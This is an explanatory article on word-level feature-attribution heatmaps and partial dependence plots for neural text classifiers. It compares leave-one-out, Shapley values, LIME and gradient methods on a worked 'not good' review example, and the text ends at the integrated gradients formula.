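# Feature-importance heatmaps and partial dependence plots for explaining neural text models

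## Heatmaps, partial dependence plots, and local and global explanations

Feature-importance methods find which parts of an input a machine-learning model's output depends on. For a text, they give each word a number for how much it affected one output of a neural network, such as the classification of a film review as positive. The usual way to show these numbers is a heatmap, which colours each word of the text according to its number. A partial dependence plot is a graph of how a model's average output over many texts changes as one feature of those texts changes, such as their length or the presence of a particular word.

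Demand for such pictures came with neural networks. Natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, long relied on hand-written rules, decision trees and logistic regression, whose workings a person can inspect. Deep learning models gave better results but were harder to inspect, as Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues recount in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020).

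### What a text classifier takes in and gives out

A neural network computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into them. Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline*, a lesson in an online course on language models, divides a sentiment classifier's work into preprocessing, a pass through the model, and postprocessing. In preprocessing, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its index in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses this index to look up the token's embedding, a row of numbers in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. A text of 20 tokens becomes 20 rows, which the network then combines. The simplest designs average the rows or join them end to end.

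The model's final layer outputs logits, one raw score per class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Calvin University's teaching notebook *Logits in Causal Language Models* covers the same conversion for a model that predicts the next word. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits.

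Hugging Face runs its classifier on "I hate this so much!" and gets "negative" with a probability of 0.9995. A sentence about having waited a whole life for the course comes out "positive" at 0.960. These probabilities differ by only about 0.04, but working the softmax backwards gives a gap between the logits of about 7.5 for the first sentence and about 3.2 for the second. A word that shifts the logit a good deal may hardly move a probability that is already near 0 or 1, so it matters whether someone is explaining the logit or the probability.

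### The review example

The review example uses an invented sentiment model that is simple enough to check by hand. It has a single logit, *z*, for "positive", which depends only on whether the text contains "good" and whether it contains "not". The probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

| Text | Contains "good" | Contains "not" | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
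| The film was long | no | no | 0 | 0.50 |
| The film was good | yes | no | +2 | 0.88 |
| The film was not long | no | yes | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| The film was not good | yes | yes | −1.5 | 0.18 |

No other word has any effect, and neither does word order, so the model is crude. It gives "The film was not long but good" a logit of −1.5, although most people would read the sentence as mild praise.

The effect of "good" on the model's logit depends on whether the review also contains "not". Adding "good" raises the logit from 0 to +2 in a review without "not", but lowers it from −0.5 to −1.5 in a review with "not". No single number describes both effects, and their average, +0.5, matches neither. If *g* and *n* equal 1 when "good" and "not" are present and 0 otherwise, the logit is 2*g* − 0.5*n* − 3*gn*. The last term is an interaction, which is nonzero only when both words are present and can't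 be attributed to either word alone.

### What a heatmap shows

Each colour in a heatmap represents an attribution score, and methods that produce these scores are called feature attribution methods. *CafGa* (2025), which presents an interactive tool for making feature attribution explanations, describes them as quantifying the contribution of each component of the input, such as a word. These heatmaps are also called saliency maps, because saliency is an older term for the importance of an input feature.

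Heatmap colour schemes vary. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020), red marks a positive contribution, blue marks a negative one, and the intensity of the colour shows the score's magnitude. A word contributes positively if it pushes the classifier towards the output being explained, whatever the word's sentiment. When the classifier predicts "negative", for example, words like "disappointing" and "suffers" contribute positively. Readers therefore need to know which output the scores refer to.

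The heatmap for "The film was not good" gives "not" and "good" one colour each, so it cannot separately show the −3 that belongs to the pair. A method that assigns all of the −3 to "not" leaves "good" at +2, a strongly positive colour, while a method that assigns it all to "good" makes that word negative. The two maps differ even though they describe the same model and the same text. Much of the disagreement between scoring methods, whether they remove words or follow the network's gradients, comes from how they divide such joint effects between words.

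Trained networks show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) gives scores for short phrases within sentences, always towards the class that the network predicted. In 213 cases of a negated positive word, such as "not good", with a negative prediction, the negation scored 2.5 and the sentiment word −1.4. In 347 cases of the "very good" type with a very positive prediction, "very" scored 1.1 and the sentiment word 4.5. The negation therefore counted towards the negative prediction and the positive word against it, which leaves "good" with its dictionary meaning. This makes the heatmap easy to read, but the scores alone do not show whether the prediction would have been more or less negative without the positive word.

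Words also interact in less obvious ways than negation. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), a study of interactions between features, finds that in sentences from a standard set of film reviews, multiple negative adjectives describing the word "movie" each get less negative attribution than they would alone. In another sentence, the word "nonprofessional" has a negative effect of its own, but the surrounding words outweigh it, so its overall score, the only one a heatmap displays, is positive.

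### What a partial dependence plot shows

A partial dependence plot shows a model's average output at each value of one feature. To compute each point, the researcher gives the feature that value in every text in a collection, runs the model on all of them, and averages the outputs. The feature may be numerical, or it may be the presence of a word, which gives a plot with two points, one for present and one for absent.

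A partial dependence plot averages over cases, so it can hide differences between them. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each case, which they called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The partial dependence plot is the average of these curves. To illustrate the problem, they simulated 1,000 observations in which the outcome rose with one variable for about half the cases and fell with it for the rest, then fitted a model to the data. The partial dependence plot was nearly flat, which would have led a reader to conclude that the variable made no difference, but the ICE curves formed two groups, one rising and one falling.

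The review example behaves the same way. For a review without "not", the ICE curve for the presence of "good" rises from 0 to +2. For a review with "not", it falls from −0.5 to −1.5. If two-thirds of the reviews contain "not", the average is −0.33 both with and without "good", so the partial dependence plot is flat even though the word changes the output for every review. With the same model, the line would rise if fewer reviews contained "not" and fall if more did.

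### Local and global explanations

A heatmap explains one output on one text, so it is a local explanation. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole collection. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the two with sample questions, "Why was this example classified as a car?" for local and "How was the conclusion derived?" for global. One could also ask the second question about a single case, so clearer questions for text are "why this output for this text?" and "how does the model behave over these texts?". Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, advise anyone building an interpretable model to choose between local and global explanations before considering the users' time and expertise.

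"Global" has a strict sense and a loose one. Luo and colleagues use the strict one, in which a person can follow the model's whole logic to every possible outcome, as with a decision tree. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) counts any description of overall behaviour across many inputs, including patterns in a dataset. A partial dependence plot is global only in this looser sense, because it shows the average effect of one feature over a chosen set of texts. *VINE* (2019), a paper on visualising interactions, calls the plot a common form of global explanation and classes ICE curves as "nominally" local, because each belongs to one data point. For the same review, an ICE curve shows how the prediction changes as one feature varies across its values, while a heatmap gives each word a single score.

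Whether a person needs local or global explanations depends on what they have to decide. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) say that physicians and customers need local explanations because they care about the decision in front of them, while scientists and business managers mostly want broad patterns, which global explanations provide. Developers need local explanations to investigate a strange error and global ones to improve the model. Text makes global explanations harder to produce, because there are so many possible texts that an explanation in terms of raw words soon becomes unmanageable.

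Most early research focused on local explanations. Danilevsky and colleagues searched four major NLP conferences from 2013 to 2019 for papers with words like "explainability" or "interpretability" in their titles. They found 107 and kept the 50 that focused on how a model arrives at its result. Of those, 46 gave local explanations and 4 gave global ones. Feature importance was the main technique in 29 of the 50, and every paper that used it displayed the result as some form of saliency picture.

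The ratio of 46 to 4 overstates the imbalance in the field at large because the survey's stated scope was explanations that justify predictions, which excluded work on understanding a model's behaviour in general. Calderon and Reichart included a much wider range of work, such as probing, which tests what information a network's internal states contain. They used a language model to sort about 2,000 papers from 2015 to 2024 and checked a sample of 100 by hand. Within NLP, 57.3% of the papers were local and 42.7% global. In neuroscience, where researchers compare models with brains, three quarters were global. Feature attribution was still the most common approach in NLP, but its share fell from about 45% in 2017 to about 30% in 2024 as explanations in prose became more common.

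By 2026, the field's classifications had expanded beyond local and global explanations. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) lists a third level, mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the internal structures that produce an output. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* reports that NLP work still commonly emphasises local explanations because single predictions are easier to inspect and validate. They are easier to inspect, but not necessarily easier to validate.

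### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches what the model actually does. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often conflate the two, and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that looks sensible but has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction. Of the 50 papers in the survey by Danilevsky and colleagues, 32 had no standardised evaluation of their explanations or only an informal one. The informal evaluations typically discussed how well some examples agreed with human intuition, which is evidence of plausibility.

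A heatmap can help users make better decisions without faithfully showing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions with them, even though every highlight was arbitrary. People also cannot judge faithfulness by looking at a heatmap, because they would already need to know how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation.

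A heatmap can also be accurate even when it looks wrong. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* notes that a counter-intuitive heatmap may mean that the explanation method is bad or that the classifier made a mistake. In the review example, the model treats "The film was not long but good" as a complaint, so a heatmap with a heavily negative "not" is correct. Most readers would think the heatmap was wrong, but it would be a worse explanation if it hid the model's mistake.

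Jacovi and Goldberg also note that tests of heatmaps usually assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest, an assumption they do not endorse. In the review example, it holds for "The film was good", where +2 for "good" and 0 for everything else fully accounts for the logit, but it fails for "The film was not good". A method can therefore be trustworthy for one sentence and misleading for another, even on the same model. This supports their proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and measure it for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

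Checking is easy here because the table has only four rows. A trained network has no such table, so researchers use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, reports that the results of these tests can vary between tasks and models, and that validating faithfulness is still an open problem.

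## Scoring words by removing or replacing them

The most direct way to find out how much a model's output depends on a word is to remove the word, run the model again and compare the two outputs. This requires no access to the network's internals, so it also works on a model that returns only its outputs. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which output they explain, and how they combine many outputs into one result. These three choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by mixing them.

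In the formulas below, *f*(*S*) is the model's output when the text keeps only the words in the set *S*, and *N* is the set of all *n* words. The calculations use "The film was not good" from the review example, which has a logit of −1.5. The logit is +2 without "not", −0.5 without "good" and 0 without either, and the other words have no effect.

### Leave-one-out

The leave-one-out score of a word *i* is the output on the full text minus the output without that word:

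score(*i*) = *f*(*N*) − *f*(*N* without *i*)

For "good" this is −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1.0, and for "not" it is −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. A text of *n* words takes *n* + 1 model calls, one for the full text and one for each removal.

The two scores add up to −4.5, although the logit is only −1.5. The extra −3 is the interaction between "not" and "good". Deleting either word removes this interaction, so both leave-one-out scores include all of it. Repeated words cause the opposite error. Deleting either "good" from "The film was good, really good" leaves the other in place, so the logit stays at +2 and both copies score 0. A heatmap of these scores would be blank, even though "good" alone produced the output.

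In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied leave-one-out to three neural sentiment classifiers for film reviews. They scored each word by the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label when the word was removed. A negative score means the model did better without the word, which made the scores useful for finding errors. In the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", "revelatory" scored −0.90. In the strongly positive "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", "bonehead" scored −0.82. Dividing by the original log-probability inflates the scores when a model was already almost certain, which may be why "masterpiece" scored 104 in one network and 3.3 in another.

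### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a text, the calculation starts from the reference input, with every word absent, and adds the words one at a time. Each word gets credit for the change in the model's output when it is added. That change depends on the order in which the words are added, so the Shapley value averages it over all orders.

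The words "not" and "good" can be added in two orders. If "good" is added first, it raises the logit from 0 to +2, and "not" then lowers it to −1.5, a change of −3.5. If "not" is added first, it lowers the logit from 0 to −0.5, and "good" then lowers it to −1.5, a change of −1.0. The average change is therefore +0.5 for "good" and −2.0 for "not". These averages add up to the logit of −1.5 because each includes half of the −3 interaction.

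The general formula groups the orders by the set *S* of words that arrive before word *i*:

φ(*i*) = sum over all *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

Here |*S*| is the number of words in *S*, and the fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly those words come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a set of techniques for estimating Shapley values for model outputs. They also proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one effect per feature, only Shapley values have three properties:

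- **Local accuracy:** the scores, added to the output on the reference input, give the model's output on the text.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input scores 0.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score does not fall.

Leave-one-out lacks local accuracy, as the total of −4.5 shows. The proof assumes that a method of removing words has already been chosen, so two people can both compute correct Shapley values and still disagree if one deletes words and the other masks them. The proof also doesn't establish that everyone should want these properties. For example, the +0.5 for "good" matches neither of the word's actual effects on the logit.

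An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the words, which takes 2^*n* model calls, or 32 for five words and 1,048,576 for twenty. The simplest shortcut is to draw a few random orders, build the text up word by word in each, and average the changes. With *m* orders this takes at most *m*(*n* − 1) + 2 calls, because all orders share the empty text and the full one. A hundred orders of a twenty-word text take 1,902 calls. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that sampling orders works well for small or nearly linear models, but that a modified form of LIME, which fits a regression, gave much more accurate estimates for two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used only 3 of 100.

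### LIME and Kernel SHAP

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a linear function that approximates the model near one text and uses the function's coefficients as scores. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME traced one of the classifier's predictions to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

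The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the text, 5,000 by default, each with a random selection of words missing.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear function that predicts the model's output from which words are present.

Written out, the fit chooses an intercept β₀ and one coefficient β*ᵢ* per word to minimise

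sum over copies *j* of π*ⱼ* × [ *f*(*Sⱼ*) − β₀ − sum of β*ᵢ* over the words in *Sⱼ* ]²

where *Sⱼ* is the set of words that copy *j* keeps and π*ⱼ* is its weight. The software adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which hardly matters with 5,000 copies and a few dozen words. The cost is one model call per copy, whatever the length of the text, although longer texts need more copies for stable scores. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to a fixed number of words, so a word can be blank on a LIME heatmap merely because it missed the cut.

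Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default settings. For each copy, LIME draws the number of words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. It removes every occurrence of a chosen word, so the two "good"s in "The film was good, really good" share one score. The weight depends only on *t*, the share of distinct words that the copy has lost:

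π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − *t*))² / (2ν²) )

The bandwidth ν sets how quickly the weight falls, and its default is 0.25. With that default, a text that has lost half its words has a weight of 0.50, and an empty text has a weight of 0.0003.

Keeping "The film was" fixed and removing only "not" and "good" gives four texts, few enough to work the example by hand. With equal weights, each coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "good" this is (2 − 1.5)/2 − (0 − 0.5)/2 = +0.5, and for "not" it is (−0.5 − 1.5)/2 − (0 + 2)/2 = −2.0. These coefficients equal the Shapley values only because there are two words, and the two calculations generally differ when there are three or more.

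If the empty text, which has neither word, gets a smaller weight *w* while the other three texts keep a weight of 1, the coefficient of "good" becomes −1 + 6*w*/(3*w* + 1), and that of "not" becomes −3.5 + 6*w*/(3*w* + 1). At *w* = 1/3, "good" scores 0. As *w* approaches 0, the scores approach the leave-one-out scores of −1.0 and −3.5, because the three remaining texts fix the three unknowns of the linear function exactly, and leave-one-out compares the same three texts.

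In practice, LIME can remove any of the five words. With the default settings and unlimited copies of the sentence, the formulas give "good" a score of +0.04 and "not" a score of −2.46. "The", "film" and "was" each get +0.13, although the model ignores them. A linear function cannot represent the interaction between "not" and "good", and the fit spreads part of the error over the other words.

| Method | "good" | "not" | "The", "film", "was" |
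|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −1.0 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Shapley values | +0.5 | −2.0 | 0 |
| LIME, two words, equal weights | +0.5 | −2.0 | fixed |
| LIME, two words, empty text at weight 1/3 | 0 | −2.5 | fixed |
| LIME, two words, empty text near weight 0 | −1.0 | −3.5 | fixed |
| LIME, five words, default weights | +0.04 | −2.46 | +0.13 each |

Such changes of sign also occur with real models. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one document against the bandwidth. It was negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, and they know of no principled way to choose between such values. But they also prove that LIME gives meaningful scores for linear models and simple decision trees.

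Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make the same regression return Shapley values. Their version, Kernel SHAP, gives a text that keeps *k* of its *n* words the weight

π = (*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*) ]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *n*. For a five-word text, the weight is 0.2 if the text keeps one word or four, and 0.067 if it keeps two or three. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the linear function has to match the model exactly on both. LIME's default does nearly the opposite with the empty text, which it all but ignores.

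In the review example, Kernel SHAP's linear function must therefore equal 0 with both words removed and −1.5 with both present. "Good" alone gives +2 and "not" alone gives −0.5, so their sum is +1.5, which is 3 too high. The least-squares solution subtracts 1.5 from each, giving "good" a score of +0.5 and "not" a score of −2.0. An exact fit still needs all 2^*n* texts, so for longer texts the software uses a sample of them, and the user sets the number of calls.

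### Why one word can get opposite colours

In "The film was not good", leave-one-out colours "good" as negative, and Shapley values colour it as positive. Both calculations are correct, but they use different comparisons. Leave-one-out keeps "not" in the text and compares the scores with and without "good" (−1.5 and −0.5), so it shows what deleting "good" would do to this review. Half of the Shapley value comes from that same comparison, and the other half comes from comparing "The film was" with "The film was good", where "good" adds 2. LIME can colour "good" either way, depending on how much weight it gives to the text without either word.

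The choice of method should depend on the question. Leave-one-out is the right method for finding out what would happen if the writer had left out a word, and averaging in texts that nobody wrote obscures the answer. Dividing the whole output among the words requires scores that add up, and therefore some rule for splitting interactions. Shapley values split a two-word interaction equally, but this is a convention, since nothing in the review model assigns 1.5 of the 3 points to "good".

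Two heatmaps can be compared only if they also explain the same output. LIME explains the probability of a class by default, but the calculations above use the logit. For the probability of "positive", leave-one-out gives "good" a score of −0.20 and Shapley gives it +0.09, so the two methods still disagree, but their scores are on a different scale.

A method could also report the interaction separately. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested several methods that do this. One was the Shapley interaction index, which would assign −3 to the pair "not" and "good". They used small networks trained to perfect accuracy on artificial languages with known grammars. The methods' performance varied widely, and success on the artificial languages did not reliably predict success on a large language model.

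### What an absent word means

All these formulas need the network's output for a text in which some words are absent. To remove a word, one can delete it, replace it with a mask, or substitute another word. The review model gives the same logit for "The film was not", for the same text with a mask at the end, and for "The film was not long". A trained network may give three different outputs, and so three different scores for "good" from the same formula.

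Deleting a word tests what would happen if the writer had left it out, but it also moves every later word to an earlier position. If a classifier depends on the third token of a text, deleting the second changes the output because a different token is now third, and the method attributes that change to the deleted token.

Replacing a word with a mask keeps the other words in their places. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical analysis of explanations for a transformer network, describes LIME as masking words with the unknown-word token, UNK. The output then shows how the model responds when a word is present but its identity is hidden, but only to the extent that the model learned in training to treat the mask as missing information. Jumelet and Zuidema note that a model may behave erratically on such unfamiliar input. The same objection applies to tests that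 evaluate heatmaps by deleting words.

Substitution avoids some of the strangeness by averaging the output over several replacement words. The replacements may depend on the words that remain in the text, or they may come from a general distribution that ignores those words:

- **Dependent on the context:** *f*(*S*) = average output over replacements that are likely given *S*
- **Independent of the context:** *f*(*S*) = average output over replacements drawn regardless of *S*

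Suppose a language model fills the gap in "The film was not ___" with "good" 60% of the time and otherwise with words that the review model ignores. The average logit is 0.6 × (−1.5) + 0.4 × (−0.5) = −1.1, so the leave-one-out score of "good" shrinks from −1.0 to −0.4. The score now measures what the word adds to what the context suggested. A highly predictable word can therefore score close to zero even if the review model depends on it. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* scores words this way, using the language model BERT to propose the replacements.

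Researchers disagree about whether replacement words should depend on the context. Covert and colleagues argue that they should, because only this approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Jumelet and Zuidema describe a causal argument for independent replacement, in which removing a word is an intervention and should break its connection to the remaining words. In a Shapley calculation, context-dependent replacement can give a score to a word that the model does not use, because that word makes another word more likely. This is reasonable for measuring the information in a text. Independent replacement is better for a heatmap of what the network uses, although it produces odder sentences.

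In *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) propose FRED, which replaces a word with a random one of the same part of speech and, if the word expresses a sentiment, of the opposite sentiment. They reason that swapping "great" for "amazing" would probably change the prediction little, whereas swapping it for "awful" shows the word's influence. The score then compares "great" with its opposite rather than with no word at all. If the review model gave "The film was bad" a logit of −2 instead of its actual value, the score of "good" in "The film was good" would double from +2 to +4. This method needs a collection of texts from which to draw the replacements, but FRED can use a mask instead.

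### Reference words for financial texts

In finance, specialists often know what a neutral version of a sentence would be. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, use this knowledge to write the reference input by hand. In one example, FinBERT, a sentiment model for financial language, is applied to a statement that a company reported strong earnings for the quarter. The score is the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative", which is 0.94 for this statement. For the reference, they drop "strong" and replace "earnings" with "financial statement", which lowers the score to −0.04, close to neutral.

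The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong" and 0.05 for "earnings". When "stable" replaces "strong", the values are 0.57 for "stable" and 0.34 for "earnings". Chen and Guo attribute this to an interaction, since "stable" is vague until the reader knows what is stable. The scores depend on the chosen substitutes. The 0.05 means "earnings" is barely more positive than "financial statement" in these contexts, and replacing it with a blank might have given a different score.

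Chen and Guo also describe what a financial expert would expect and prove that Shapley values with a fixed reference meet these expectations. For instance, if a word raises the output relative to its substitute in every context, its score cannot be negative. This condition is demanding, and "good" does not meet it in the review example, so the theorem does not determine the sign of its score.

Their sector classifier gives a real case in which the method affects the conclusion. The company is Upstart, which uses AI in lending, and the model is BART-Large-MNLI, a general-purpose language model. Removing "AI" and "lending" from a short description of the company gives four texts:

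| The company is a leading … | Probability of technology | Probability of finance |
|---|---|---|
| marketplace | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| AI marketplace | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| lending marketplace | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| AI lending marketplace | 0.56 | 0.33 |

For the finance class, the Shapley values are −0.31 for "AI" and +0.48 for "lending", so "lending" has the larger effect. Leave-one-out scores from the same table are 0.33 − 0.82 = −0.49 for "AI" and 0.33 − 0.03 = +0.30 for "lending", so "AI" has the larger effect. The two methods agree on the sign of each word's effect but differ on which word matters more.

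Chen and Guo reduce the computation needed for long documents by scoring whole passages. They asked ChatGPT-5.2 to rate the risk in the risk-factors section of companies' annual reports from 0 to 10, and treated the text under each heading as one feature. Six headings require 2⁶ = 64 subsets, whereas testing every subset of thousands of words would be infeasible. They measured each heading's contribution to the total score by comparison with an empty text, and its contribution to the change since the previous year by comparison with that year's text.

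With the empty reference, the 2022 report of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, received a 10. Credit risks contributed 4.04 of this, market and liquidity risks 2.75, and general risk factors 0.22. Chen and Guo consider the result reasonable because the bank failed over such risks. This makes the explanation plausible, but not necessarily faithful. The collapse also happened well before the release of ChatGPT-5.2, so the rating may reflect training data about the bank's failure. Wells Fargo, which was still operating, also received a 10 for its 2024 report, so the overall rating did not distinguish it from the failed bank.

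### Checking a LIME fit

A LIME heatmap shows the coefficients of the linear function, so it describes the network only as well as that function approximates it. The tutorial for eli5's *TextExplainer*, a Python implementation of LIME, discusses how to tell a correct explanation from "a nice-looking lie". In its first example, a classifier assigns a message about kidney stones to the medical newsgroup with a probability of 0.995. Deleting the highlighted words, including "kidney", "stones", "medication" and "pain", lowers the probability to 0.376. The drop confirms that the words matter as a group, but does not check their individual scores.

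The tutorial's second check compares the simple imitation with the original classifier on a fresh set of distorted texts, and reports two measures of fidelity. One is accuracy, the share of texts on which both choose the same class. The other is the mean Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart their probabilities are and is 0 for a perfect match. Both give more weight to texts close to the original. The tutorial then applies the check to classifiers whose workings are known:

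| What the classifier uses | What *TextExplainer* changes | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | Words | 0.986 | 0.020 |
| "Medication", and whether the text length is odd | Words | 0.791 | 0.331 |
| Groups of 4 or 5 characters | Words | 0.924 | 0.020 |
| Groups of 4 or 5 characters | Characters, 5,000 texts | 0.557 | 0.221 |
| Groups of 4 or 5 characters | Characters, 50,000 texts | 0.860 | 0.060 |
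| Groups of 4 or 5 characters | At most 3 characters per text | 0.999 | 0.710 |

The check works for the odd-length classifier. *TextExplainer* finds "medication" but misses the length rule, and it scores poorly on both accuracy and divergence. Adding odd and even length as features raises the accuracy to 1.0 and lowers the divergence to 0.025.

The check largely fails for the classifier that reads groups of characters. When *TextExplainer* removes whole words, the divergence is 0.020, the same as for the classifier that uses words. The accuracy is somewhat lower, although a user with no other information might well accept it. The heatmap also looks sensible, but it does not match the classifier's own weights. The fit predicts the effect of removing whole words, and the test texts contain no other kind of change. Changing single characters would expose the problem, but even 50,000 distorted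 texts did not produce a clean explanation.

High accuracy can also come from distorted texts that are too easy to classify. When *TextExplainer* changes at most three characters, nearly every text stays in the medical class, so an imitation that always predicts "medical" is almost always right. The divergence of 0.710 shows that the imitation has not learned the probabilities.

The review example has the same weakness. With equal weights on the four texts, the linear function misses every logit by 0.75, yet it gets the sign right for all three texts whose logit is not zero. As the weight of the text with neither word approaches 0, the errors on the other three texts and the total weighted error also approach 0. But the function's prediction for the text with neither word approaches 3, while the model's logit is 0. Unweighted errors, grouped by how many words each text has lost, are therefore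 worth checking as well. Large errors on the shorter texts indicate interactions that one score per word cannot show.

The random choice of distorted texts is another source of error. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME's explanations have several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Repeating the run with other random seeds and bandwidths shows which scores are stable in size and sign. It cannot show whether the classifier reads whole words, because every run that removes whole words assumes that it does.

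## Scoring words from gradients, relevance and attention

Removal methods use only a model's outputs, so they need many model calls. If the network's weights are available, a single backward pass can score every word at once. The pass starts at the output and moves back through the layers to the token embeddings, using the same calculation that training uses to work out how each weight should change. Gradient methods compute slopes during this pass, while relevance propagation computes shares of the output. Attention weights need no backward pass, because the network computes them on its way to the output.

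### Gradient and gradient times input

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to an input, or how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. A word is either present or absent, so the formula of the review example has to accept values in between:

*F*(*g*, *n*) = 2*g* − 0.5*n* − 3*gn*

For *g* and *n* from 0 to 1, the slope for "good" is 2 − 3*n* and the slope for "not" is −0.5 − 3*g*.

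"The film was good" has *g* = 1 and *n* = 0, so the slopes are +2 for "good" and −3.5 for "not". The review does not contain "not", so the −3.5 describes what adding it would do. Multiplying each slope by its input gives +2 for "good" and 0 for "not". The plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a word, while gradient times input estimates how much the word contributed.

For "The film was not good", both inputs are 1, so gradient times input gives "good" a score of −1.0 and "not" a score of −3.5. These match the leave-one-out scores, so they also add up to −4.5 instead of −1.5. The two methods agree here because *F* is linear in each input when the other is fixed, so the slope at 1 exactly predicts the change when that input drops to 0. In a trained network, gradient times input only estimates the effect of replacing the token's embedding with a zero vector, and the estimate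 can be far off if the slope changes between the two.

### From a vector to one number

A token's embedding has hundreds or thousands of entries, and the gradient has one slope for each of them. A heatmap needs one number per token. If *e* is the embedding and *d* the vector of slopes, three common choices are:

- the norm of the gradient, √(sum of *dₖ*²)
- the sum of the gradient, *d*₁ + *d*₂ + …
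- gradient times input, *e*₁*d*₁ + *e*₂*d*₂ + …

Suppose a token has the embedding (1, 2) and the slopes (4, −2). The norm of the slopes is 4.5, their sum is 2, and gradient times input is 4 − 4 = 0. The norm is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word counts for or against the output. Gradient times input keeps the sign, but effects within the token can cancel, so a token can score 0 even when the model is quite sensitive to it. *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model* (Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues, 2018) uses the plain sum, which is harder to interpret. It measures the effect of raising every entry of the embedding by the same small amount, which does not correspond to any particular change of word.

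*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) takes the absolute value of gradient times input for each word and divides it by the total for the text. In "The film was not good", this gives "good" 22% and "not" 78%. The percentages are easy to compare, but taking absolute values hides the fact that both words lowered the logit. Dividing by the total also hides the overall size of the scores, so a text with very small scores can be coloured as strongly as any other.

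### Saturation

The choice between logit and probability matters more for gradients than for removal. The slope of the probability *p* is the slope of the logit multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*). At a logit of 0 this factor is 0.25. At a logit of 5 the probability is 0.993 and the factor is 0.0066, so a word with a logit slope of 2 has a probability slope of only 0.013. When a prediction is very confident, the probability gradients are therefore tiny for every word, including the words that produced the confidence. The factor is the same for all words in a text, so it does not change their ranking, but it differs between texts and distorts comparisons between them. Explaining the logit avoids this problem.

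Explaining the logit does not help when the flat region lies inside the network. Suppose a network's logit for "The film was good, really good" is 2 × min(1, *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* stand for the two copies of "good". One copy is enough to reach the cap, so when both are present, each slope is 0 and the heatmap is blank, as it was for leave-one-out.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by averaging the slope along a straight path from a reference input *x*′ to the real input *x*, and multiplying the average by the distance covered:

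score(*i*) = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [slope of *F* for input *i* at *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)] dα

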